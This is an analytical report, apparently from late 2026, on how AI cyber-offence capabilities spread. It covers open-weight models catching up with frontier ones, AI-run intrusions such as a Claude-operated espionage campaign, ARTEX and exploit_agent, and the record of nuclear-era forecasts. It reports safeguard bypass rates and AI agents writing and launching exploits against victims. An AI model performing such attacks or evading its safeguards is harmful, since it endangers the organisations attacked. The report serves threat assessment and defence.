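Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in emphasising the danger of the model's open release. However, ExploitBench scores from two governments' institutes support the narrower claim that GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos Preview at turning a known flaw into an exploit. For that skill, an access delay of four to five months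 is a reasonable estimate. For running a whole attack on a network, the delay was probably longer, and GLM-5.3 may not have ended it.

By then Anthropic also had a later model, Mythos 5, available only to vetted organisations. The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison of it with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent against 83.8 on the CyberGym test. Mythos 5 was far ahead on ExploitBench, with 78.0 per cent against 54.4. In a timed test, Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-development tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 completed 130. A defender with access to Mythos 5 would still have had a considerable advantage over an attacker using GLM-5.3.

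### From a test score to an attacker's ability

Every estimate of the lag depends on which models count as the frontier. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it, so the lag measured from when the capability first existed is longer than four to five months. Some people also have open-weight models before their release. Z.ai's staff and partners had GLM-5.3 at least two weeks before everyone else, and a government able to put pressure on the company could have had it early too.

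Safeguards make the measured lag less relevant to attackers. CAISI tested closed models without their extra filters, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, but a criminal with an ordinary account would still face those filters. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. A criminal may therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger closed model, even though GLM-5.3 is months behind on the tests.

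Limited hardware adds to the delay for anyone who has to run a model at home. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's general performance within a year. A lone hacker who won't rent computing power, perhaps for fear of leaving records, may have to wait up to a year.

The ranges also let a model fail without consequences. The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route in. Kimi K3 completed it in one run out of ten, and the best closed models in six or seven. If a model can retry without penalty and each run is independent, 20 runs of Kimi K3 give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as two runs of a model that succeeds seven times in ten. In a guarded network, the first failed run might alert the defenders and ruin the other 19. Unreliable models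 are therefore further behind against active defenders than a comparison of their best runs suggests.

Finally, an attacker still has to get a downloaded model working. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and checked its installation by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. Few criminal groups would be so careful. Even the Japanese institute's specialists, who had the full GLM-5.3 model, at first got less than a tenth of its ability out of it. They found the problem by reading the logs. A competent gang could do the same, but an amateur might decide the model was useless and give up. Researchers have to turn to incident reports to find out which groups got a model working and whether they used it against anyone.

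## Reports of actual use by states and criminals

Incident reports are evidence of both adoption and use, because an attack that uses an AI system shows that someone got the system working and chose to use it. The reports come mostly from AI developers and security companies, which see different parts of an attack and mean different things by "autonomous".

### From a coding tool to automated break-ins

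Anthropic's account of the September 2025 espionage campaign gives unusual detail on how the attackers divided work between Claude and human operators. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If Claude's 80 to 90 per cent share of the work fully replaced human work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, though checking for results that Claude had invented would have reduced that gain.

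The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools and used its own programming to connect them to Claude. It also seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, so it already had an organisation that could use what the AI obtained. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, which presents the HACCA report's findings, suggests reading the campaign as a state trying out autonomous capabilities piece by piece.

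Google regularly reports on attackers' use of AI, drawing on misuse of its Gemini models, Mandiant's investigations and its own tracking of hacking groups. In November 2025, Google reported the first malware it had seen that queried a language model while running, and called the technique nascent. In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents, although Anthropic had already described a campaign that an agent mostly carried out. By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift to industrial-scale use.

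The September edition, in which Google described a move "from prompting to autonomy", included a criminal case. According to CyberInsider, a financially motivated attacker used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that agents also carried out the initial break-in to a cloud system, but CyberInsider attributes that step to the attacker. A forecaster rating how autonomous the attack was would get a different answer from each article.

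A state case in October involved a tool that anyone could download. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other organisations' computers. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government. The tool, ARTEX, is scaffolding that lets a language model plan and run attacks on a network, supposedly to test its security.

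Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that the group reached more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts, at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. An ordinary script can try passwords that fast, so the rate is weak evidence of AI. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, gives better evidence. In several cases the group went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours, although most of its attempts failed. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* reports independent data consistent with Microsoft's account, but describes a person steering scripted tools.

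Google's next report, in November, described attackers moving from basic prompting to systems of several autonomous agents. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains the main case, a system that Google calls exploit_agent. The system compares widely used software before and after a patch, infers what flaw the patch fixed, writes an exploit and launches it, all without human involvement. Epoch AI had shown in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could do the exploit-writing step.

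Google attributes exploit_agent to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but does not name a group or state. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. One script deleted the remote-control programs that rival attackers had left on the same victims' servers, which suggests the operators expected competition.

| Reported | Actor | What the AI did | Model or tool | Source |
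|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Malware authors | Wrote or altered code while the malware ran | PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTSTEAL | Google |
| November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people approving key steps | Claude Code | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Financially motivated attacker | Built and launched a password-stealing operation | Several agents and a coding chatbot | CyberInsider |
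| October 2026 | China-aligned group Storm-0940 | Sped up break-ins, with an operator steering | ARTEX | Microsoft, Huntress |
| November 2026 | Russian speakers, affiliation unknown | Every step from studying a patch to breaking in | exploit_agent, with frontier and locally run models | Otto |
| November 2026 | Unnamed attackers of a US aerospace organisation and others in Asia | Not specified | CAIRN and PentAGI, both open source | Otto |
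| November 2026 | China-linked group | Framework still under construction, probably for spying | Its own framework | Otto |

The first detected criminal case seems to have come six to ten months after the first detected state case. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, and the password-stealing case seems to date from the second quarter of 2026. This gap is an uncertain measure of how far criminals lag behind states, because earlier cases may have gone undetected and stealing passwords in bulk is easier than spying on large technology companies.

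None of the cases in the table is clearly a HACCA. The most autonomous, exploit_agent, automates breaking in, but Otto does not describe it finding its own money and servers. Its attacks also left obvious traces, which makes a long campaign against alert defenders harder.

Most reported use is also more modest than these cases. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) reviewed government assessments and company reports up to the spring of 2026 and found that AI mostly made existing methods faster and cheaper. Koch expected ordinary criminals to benefit through packaged tools and services, without becoming expert hackers. ARTEX is one such package.

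### Counting ARTEX consoles

On 8 October 2026, ARTEX's developer removed its code from GitHub, a site for sharing software, and announced that the project would go closed source. Operators control ARTEX through a web page, or console, which they host themselves. The Hacker News (2026) reports in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* that researchers could find these consoles by searching records of the public internet for their browser icon. Every version shows the same icon, including the English translation and several renamed copies.

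Between 1 June and 24 November, they found 8,427 exposed consoles, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day the original was removed, and by 24 November other users had copied its code into more than 6,900 projects.

| Period in 2026 | New exposed consoles a week |
|---|---|
| August | Fewer than 10 |
| 1 September to 8 October | About 130 |
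| 8 October to 24 November | Mostly 900 to 1,300 |

The middle row is an estimate. The totals imply that 831 consoles appeared before the removal. If June and July had about as few new installations as August, about 700 of those consoles appeared in the last five weeks before the removal. On that estimate, new installations had already risen more than tenfold by then. The removal did not stop the spread, but it may not have caused the later acceleration. The translation opened ARTEX to more users, and Microsoft's report on 21 October publicized it.

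An exposed console proves that someone installed ARTEX and left its control page open to the internet. It does not prove that the operator connected a capable model to ARTEX, attacked anyone or broke into a network. Of the four stages, the evidence therefore establishes only that this person had access and had begun adoption. Many consoles belong to researchers and to testers who attack networks with the owners' permission.

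The number of operators is also uncertain. The researchers counted internet addresses, so an operator who moved to a new server appears twice. The roughly 4,200 consoles online in the final week are a better guide to current use than the total, since operators had less time to move. If every operator changed address once that week, there were still about 2,100. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found only 1,465 exposed hosts in early November. The two figures are compatible if Censys counted only consoles running at one time.

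The median console stayed online for eight days. This is weak evidence that most people tried ARTEX and gave up, because more than half of the consoles probably first appeared in the last 30 days of the data, too late to be observed for a month. Of the roughly 3,000 to 4,500 older consoles, 1,458 lasted at least 30 days, or about a third to a half. Long-lived consoles are better evidence of adoption than short-lived ones, though a research team can also keep one running.

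The count also misses any group that puts its console behind a firewall or changes the icon. Comparing Censys's list with the other researchers' would not help, because neither can include a hidden console. One state group, Storm-0940, is known to use ARTEX, and Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of attackers using it and similar frameworks, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of the malicious share.

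Copies are also likely to stay in use whatever the original developer does, as pirated copies of Cobalt Strike did. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) describes an FBI warning that modified copies and a paid edition remained in use in late November. One copy contained a backdoor, so criminals who adopt second-hand tools risk giving someone else access to their own servers.

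### Black October

In the second half of October 2026, a run of serious software flaws became public within days. People began calling it "Black October", according to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). The best-known flaws were in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and could let an attacker take control of a web server.

Defenders found the PHP flaws with AI. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. They planned to publish a fix on 21 October, but the news leaked more than six hours early. Some site owners took their sites offline while they waited for the fix. Amazon had seen attacks as early as 17 October, so at least one attacker knew of a flaw before the public did.

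| Event | What happened | AI's known role |
|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Researchers found and reported them | GPT-5.6 Sol helped find them |
| PHP attacks from 17 October | Attackers exploited a flaw before the fix | Unknown |
| Exploits published after the fix | Hundreds appeared, but most did not work | Probably wrote many of them |
| 4chan and other sites restricted or shut | Owners took precautions | None |
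| Internet Archive outage | Staff saw attacks and went offline briefly | Claude helped repair old versions of PHP |
| ConnectWise attack | A China-aligned group broke in | ARTEX, with an operator steering |
| Binance pauses withdrawals | Hackers may have robbed the cryptocurrency exchange | Unknown |

Only the ConnectWise attack is a well-documented case of attackers breaking in with an AI agent. The PHP flaws may still be evidence that flaws are becoming harder to keep secret. Dan Lorenc, whose company helped test the fix, said his team found the same flaw in one night by asking a frontier model to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. But the team already knew that something was coming in PHP, which greatly narrowed the search. Attackers who heard the same rumour could have done the same, though nobody has shown that they did.

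The number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of attacks. When defenders use AI to find and fix more flaws, the count rises even though the software is getting safer. Attackers also gain from each disclosure until users install the fix, so the effect on safety depends on how quickly users install it.

Zero-days that attackers have exploited are a better measure. According to Otto, Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026, and 22 in August 2026. If the true rate were still 11 a month and each case were independent, a month with 22 or more would occur only about once in 450 months. The cases are not fully independent, because one group can exploit several flaws, and Google may have singled out August because it was high. Even so, the rise is probably real. It does not show that AI found the flaws, and investigators may have been looking harder.

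### Did a freely available Mythos-level model matter?

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that people had exaggerated the danger of releasing an open model as capable as Mythos Preview. By his account, GLM-5.3 had reached that level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. He inferred that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's own weights had become public in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump.

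He was answering strong claims. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had warned that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities could be severe. Mowshowitz had predicted chaos if attackers got the model, a view Lambert considers more reasonable.

On 30 October Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and noted that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse. But he pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in causing harm. An attacker with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

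Mowshowitz is more worried. On 23 October he compared the PHP flaws to Y2K, the date-handling fault that programmers raced to fix before the year 2000. He thought things could have gone very badly but did not because people worked hard to prevent it, and that the world was lucky the early attacks stayed small. His explanation is plausible for PHP, where administrators worked through the night, but it is hard to test as a general argument because it is equally consistent with a calm month and a disastrous one.

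Lambert's evidence counts against the prediction of immediate disaster, but it is much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in attacks. Suppose attackers normally exploit 11 zero-days a month and a new open-weight model raises that by a quarter, to about 14. Chance alone moves the monthly count by about three, so one month of data could not reliably show the increase. Any rise would also appear in the data late, because attackers need time to get a model working and defenders need time to discover the attacks.

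His inference from GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview is even weaker. Defenders had months to use Mythos Preview to find flaws in software before anyone could download GLM-5.3. If the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April, attackers could have searched the same software at the same time. A quiet September is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened without that head start.

Black October is not good evidence against open-weight models either. A closed model found the PHP flaws, and the high count of exploited zero-days in August came before most people could get GLM-5.3's weights. Reports on exploit_agent mention locally run models but do not identify them. Lambert also argues that open models help balance attack and defence, and the Internet Archive's staff used local models to rehearse attacks on their repaired servers.

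### Why reported cases are a poor sample

Each AI provider sees mainly how its own models are used. If an attacker switches from Claude to a privately run model, Anthropic can no longer see the activity in its data and could wrongly conclude that its safeguards worked. Google can partly fill such gaps with Mandiant's investigations.

When attackers run open-weight models privately, no provider has a record of it. ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so investigators won't find it on a victim's machine and have to infer its use from behaviour, such as sign-in attempts exactly one second apart. The most detailed cases come from attackers who used a monitored service or left files where researchers could find them. Capable intelligence services probably make both mistakes less often, so the public record may understate what the best attackers can do.

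Attackers' claims about their models are unreliable too. Google's February report describes Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to offer independent models but relied on commercial ones with their safeguards bypassed. A forecaster who believed the advertising would wrongly conclude that criminals had their own model.

Reporting also grows with attention. Anthropic's November 2025 report described one group, and an index of the company's publications lists 37 group labels for a September 2026 report, but the counts aren't comparable because the later report covers many kinds of misuse. Even with comparable reports, better detection can exaggerate growth. If the number of AI-run campaigns doubled from 100 to 200 a year while the share that investigators detect rose from 5 to 20 per cent, reported campaigns would rise eightfold, from five to 40. Companies that sell AI models or security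 products also have commercial reasons to publicise striking cases.

Counting the groups that use AI has almost stopped being useful. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, that count can't rise much further through adoption, and a more useful measure is how much of an attack the AI carries out. Investigators could sort the intrusions they examine by which steps a person still performed, and report each category as a share of the total. These shares would depend less than raw counts on the number of investigations, but they would still depend on how well investigators recognise AI use.

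Governments can also collect evidence that companies can't. The HACCA researchers recommend in Just Security that US intelligence agencies prioritize collecting intelligence on hostile use of AI agents. Intercepted messages or informants could reveal a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines and has not yet attacked anyone. Much of that evidence would stay classified, so outside forecasters would still have to estimate how many such groups exist.

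## Expert forecasts and how they turned out

Governments and companies ask experts when the first HACCA will appear and how many groups already run AI agents in secret, which no one can settle by testing or counting. Experts made similar forecasts throughout the nuclear age, and most of those are now old enough to check.

### Collecting and scoring judgement

Analysts from several intelligence agencies usually write an estimate together, arguing over the text until they can all accept it. They often express probability in words such as "likely".

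Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022), in *Negative Multiplicity*, asked 30 experts separately how mature twelve military technologies were, including AI for cyber operations, and how mature they would become over the next twenty years. The panel expected the United States, Russia and China to be able to use all twelve on the battlefield by 2040. This forecast looks safe for cyber operations, since a Chinese state-sponsored group was already running AI-led espionage in September 2025. But it is little help to someone planning next year's budget, because it would be correct whether the capability arrived in 2025 or 2040.

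In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers in further rounds. Sharing the reasons clears up misunderstandings, and anonymity keeps an expert's fame from swaying the group, although some people will move towards the average just because it is the average.

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for precisely worded questions with deadlines, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards. A question could ask whether AISI will report, by a given date, that a model ran a month-long simulated campaign against active defenders without human help. This would be better than asking "Will a HACCA exist by 2030?" because people would not agree on whether one existed.

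Averaging experts' forecasts reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each of 30 experts typically misjudges a date by six years. If their errors are independent, the average will typically miss by 6/√30, or about 1.1 years. If half the variance of each expert's error comes from shared assumptions, the typical miss is 6 × √(0.5 + 0.5/30), or about 4.3 years, and adding a thousand more experts would hardly reduce it. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that US nuclear experts and policymakers share a view of history that he calls the "proliferation paradigm".

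The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. Someone who privately believes the probability is q but reports p can expect a score of

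q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q.

In a 1963 memorandum, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told President Kennedy that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade. He listed China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Ten years later, only two of them, China and Israel, had the bomb. But Yusuf points out that McNamara also rated how much each country wanted it, with China's motivation high, Israel's moderate to high, West Germany's moderate, and the others' low or unclear.

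The table scores three sets of probabilities for the eight countries. The probabilities are invented, and the last row translates McNamara's ratings into numbers.

| Forecast | China | Israel | West Germany | Each of the other five | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight are likely | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.49 |
| About two of the eight | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.19 |
| Based on the motivation ratings | 90% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 0.05 |

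McNamara's ratings contained a very good forecast, but it was lost in the headline figure of eight. However, eight questions are too few to judge any forecaster. For example, India tested a nuclear device in 1974, so a deadline of twelve years instead of ten would have tripled the score in the last row to 0.15.

### The Soviet bomb

In October 1946, US intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* describes the earlier date as only "remotely possible". The CIA repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the projections had become more precise but less accurate.

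The analysts based their forecast mainly on the supply of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which contained 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 per cent. Western governments were also restricting exports of ore-processing equipment. The analysts concluded that a shortage of uranium would hold the programme back whatever the Soviets learned from spies or captured German scientists. British intelligence reasoned similarly and forecast January 1951, which was closer but still 16 months late.

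The analysts had evidence that this reasoning was wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts noticed that this didn't fit their figures for Soviet ore, but they trusted the ore figures, which came from prewar geological surveys. The Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that those surveys had missed.

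Steury also blames the analysts for using the American bomb project as a timetable, but that criticism seems too harsh. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had just reached the point the Americans reached in December 1942, with one small working reactor. At the American pace, the earliest date for a Soviet bomb was January 1950, five months after the actual test. The first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later, compared with 31 months for the Americans. The timetable was accurate, and the analysts' mistake was to add three and a half years to it because of the uranium.

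A US State Department note from July 1949 contains a similar mistake on a smaller scale. Officials reported definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which one kind of reactor needs, but no rumours, even low-grade ones, of reactor-quality graphite. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb used graphite. The officials had warned that they could not rule graphite out.

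The analysts also gave the question little attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates that the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The National Security Archive says this was because the office was preoccupied with broader Soviet intentions.

Forecasters of Chinese AI could easily repeat with chips the mistake made with Soviet uranium, which was to base an estimate on one scarce input. Export controls do restrict the supply of chips, just as the ore shortage did handicap the Soviets. But a determined developer can distil a stronger model, rent hardware abroad or get more out of worse chips, and an estimate based only on chip supply will miss these workarounds.

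### The nuclear states that never appeared

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about most other countries. The table shows how many of the states on five lists ever built a bomb, even if they did so after the forecast's deadline.

| Forecast | States named | States that built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 | France, China, India |
| McNamara, 1963 | 8 | China, India, Israel, South Africa |
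| US intelligence, 1966 | 4 | India, Pakistan, South Africa |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | 24 | Pakistan, South Africa |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 | Pakistan, South Africa |

Beaton, a British scholar, thought that as many as 32 countries could have nuclear weapons by 1995, but eight did. He had been one of the optimists four years before making that forecast, and China's nuclear test in 1964 seems to have changed his mind. India's test in 1974 had a similar effect on the CIA, which concluded that the best available policy was to delay new nuclear powers and space them out.

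Yusuf finds that every country that built a bomb had been on the lists of suspects, but the lists also included many that never built one. US intelligence produced the best and shortest list in 1966. It judged that only India could build a bomb in the next several years, and that Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt would need more time and foreign help.

Much of the pessimism came from assuming that countries able to build nuclear bombs would want to. The National Planning Association, a private research group, used measures of industry and technology to estimate that twelve countries could build a few bombs within five years. It may well have been right, but most of those countries didn't want to, often because they trusted an American promise of protection.

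Kennedy's warning, the most famous of these forecasts, is hard to score because accounts of it differ. Yusuf gives it as 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s. A summary from the time, *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy's news conference this evening*, gives lower totals of 10 nuclear nations by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, including the four that already existed. The actual totals were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, if Israel and India count. In 2026 there are nine, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

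Kennedy's forecast was also conditional, because his figures described what might happen if talks to ban nuclear tests failed. *The President's News Conference*, the official transcript, shows that he was answering a reporter's question about the deadlock in those talks. Five months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban, and most other countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If fear of 20 nuclear states helped to bring about those treaties, the warning helped to prevent the outcome it described. That explanation can't be tested, so anyone who makes an alarming forecast can use it to excuse being wrong.

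Forecasters generally overestimated how many others would follow, and independent experts were usually even more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. It is less clear that forecasters underestimated determined rivals. Yusuf writes that US intelligence completely missed China's progress, but by his own account analysts correctly predicted in 1960 that China would test between 1962 and 1964. In 1962 they moved the date back because Soviet aid had slowed and they thought China was in technical difficulty. As with the Soviet bomb, they abandoned an early, correct forecast because they focused on an obstacle.

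US intelligence tended to overestimate how fast a rival would expand its arsenal once it had the bomb. In 1957, it expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles deployed by mid-1961, but there were four. India's first test also came later than expected. The evidence that forecasters underestimated rivals is therefore limited to the dates of first success in two countries.

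The nuclear record is a good reason to lower forecasts that assume every state able to run an attack agent will use one. Sweden, for example, could build a bomb but decided it was better off without one. Forecasts for criminals should be lowered much less, because a ransomware gang that can make money from an agent has little reason to hold back.

### The HACCA forecast

Ee and colleagues based their date for the first HACCA on METR's measure, the time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. They set the threshold at one month of expert work, or about 192 hours. If the best models now manage h hours and that figure doubles every D months, the threshold is

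D × log₂(192/h)

months away. They did the calculation twice, once for keeping a system running and once for breaking in.

| | Software engineering | Offensive cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the measurements | METR | AISI |
| Task length at the start | 6 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Starting date | December 2025 | About mid-2025 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 8 months |
| Doublings needed | 4.9 | 7.2 |
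| Threshold reached | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |

Their range of 2028 to 2030 comes from this extrapolation, which they call naive and a suggestive sketch. If a HACCA needs to handle six months of work instead of one, the range moves to 2030–2032. The required success rate matters as much. At 80 per cent, the same model in the software column could handle only 55-minute tasks, and extrapolating from there with the same doubling time gives mid-2030 instead of late 2028.

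They then sketched how HACCAs might spread. The calendar years in the table combine their stages with their range for the first one.

| Stage | Time after the first HACCA | Calendar years | Who could run one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First HACCAs | 0 | 2028–2030 | The United States and China, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars |
| Spread begins | 1 to 3 years | 2029–2033 | States such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, possibly organised criminals |
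| "Normal tech" | 3 to 7 years | 2031–2037 | Most technically skilled individuals with a few thousand dollars for computing |

Ee and colleagues say that the stages and timeline are meant as illustrations, not predictions, and that the subject needs more research. They also think the two leading powers might decide against building a HACCA, because it could be unreliable or because their lead would last only months.

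The evidence since March 2026 mostly points to an earlier first date. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. The software threshold is four doublings above that, so it would be reached in mid-2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or in mid-2027 if each takes four.

Whether progress has sped up that much is less clear. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own scores on a general index of capability. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 after two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's models were improving 4.3 times as fast as before if the faster trend starts at Opus 4.6, but only 1.9 times as fast if it starts one model earlier, at Opus 4.5. The trend depends so heavily on one model that it is a weak basis for predicting a date in 2028.

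The cyber estimate has probably proved the least accurate. AISI's trend implies that models could handle tasks of about four hours by the summer of 2026. By then the best closed models were completing The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, in six or seven runs out of ten. On the original trend, models would not have reached 20-hour tasks until early 2028. Extrapolating from 20 hours instead puts the one-month threshold in the autumn of 2028, a year and a half earlier than Ee and colleagues calculated. This date is based on a single undefended range, however, and a live network would give a later one.

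A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) can't appear until its slowest-developing skill is good enough, and that skill may be one that neither trend measures. In tests that Ee and colleagues cite, agents could rent servers through a cloud provider's software but always failed the identity checks. Even exploit_agent automated only the break-in.

The forecast for the later stages is stranger. If the first HACCA costs $20 million and an individual can later run one for $5,000, the price has fallen 4,000-fold. That requires a 3.3-fold fall each year over seven years, or a 16-fold fall each year over three. Ee and colleagues cite a twofold to threefold yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given level of ability, and at that rate a 4,000-fold fall would take at least seven and a half years. A shorter time is possible only if something removes most of the cost at once, such as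 an open-weight release or leaked scaffolding, both of which they mention.

But an open-weight release would reach all the actors in the table on the same day. Open-weight models took four to five months to match Mythos Preview at exploiting known flaws, far less than the one to three years given for the second stage. A gang with stolen money could then easily be ahead of a poor state, so the dates seem more useful than the order of actors.

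### The UK assessment and a forecast to 2029

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published an assessment that runs to 2027. Koch reports its main judgement, that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make intrusions more effective and efficient and so increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale on which "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent, so in principle someone can score the forecast.

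In practice, the NCSC could hardly have been wrong. The time between a patch and the first attack had been shrinking for years before AI agents arrived, so its prediction that this time would shrink further mostly extended the trend. There is also no agreed way to measure "more effective".

The NCSC's forecast about who would benefit was riskier. It expected only highly capable actors to use the full potential of frontier AI in the near term, while a broader group adapted commercial and open-source models. This described most of 2026 reasonably well, but it became less useful once GLM-5.3 was free to download, because the broader group could then adapt a model close to Mythos Preview in capability.

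Koch made a more detailed forecast in May 2026, divided into three periods. The first period ended in November, and some of the events forecast for the later two had already happened.

| Period | What Koch expected | What had happened by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 months | Better phishing, faster use of published flaws | Hundreds of exploits for the PHP flaws, though most did not work |
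| 6 to 18 months | Partly automated reconnaissance, help with combining exploits | Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up break-ins |
| 18 to 36 months | Criminal services that package agents, AI exploit development by capable actors | exploit_agent wrote and launched exploits by itself, and free copies of ARTEX were circulating |

Claude had already written exploit code for a state-sponsored group in September 2025, eight months before Koch's forecast, so Koch presumably meant that such attacks would become common between late 2027 and mid-2029. A few cases in 2026 can't settle whether that is right. If Koch meant the first such attacks, the forecast was at least a year too slow about the most advanced attackers. Koch didn't specify how many attacks or attackers would count as common, so readers in 2029 will still be able to disagree about whether the forecast was correct.

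### Predictions from April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Mowshowitz and Wiblin published their warnings within three days, and Lambert later collected them along with Anthropic's. None of the three warnings included an estimate of how many months proliferation would take.

Anthropic's prediction of "not long" can be scored only after someone turns it into a probability by a given date. One reader might take it to mean a 90 per cent chance within six months, while another might think of a couple of years and put the chance within six months at 40 per cent. The six-month deadline is 7 October. GLM-5.3's weights became public before that date, but whether their release fulfils the prediction depends on whether the skill in question is exploiting known flaws or attacking a whole network.

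| Meaning of "not long" | Chance within six months | Brier score if GLM-5.3 counts | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few months | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| A couple of years | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Anthropic's warning that cyber capabilities would proliferate could earn a nearly perfect score or a terrible one, depending on how it is interpreted. If "proliferate" includes spreading to rival American companies, the warning could have come true within weeks, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a similarly large jump in cyber ability that same month. Anthropic was right about the direction, and probably right to warn people before it could be sure of the date. But the warning's timing was too vague to help a hospital choose between patching its old machines by August and patching them by the following spring.

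A cruder method did better. In March, Ee and colleagues had written that open-weight models generally lag the frontier by three months. Adding three months to 7 April would have predicted an open-weight match in early July, less than two months before GLM-5.3 arrived. That prediction was specific enough to test, but one success could easily be luck, especially as estimates of the lag range from two to seven months.

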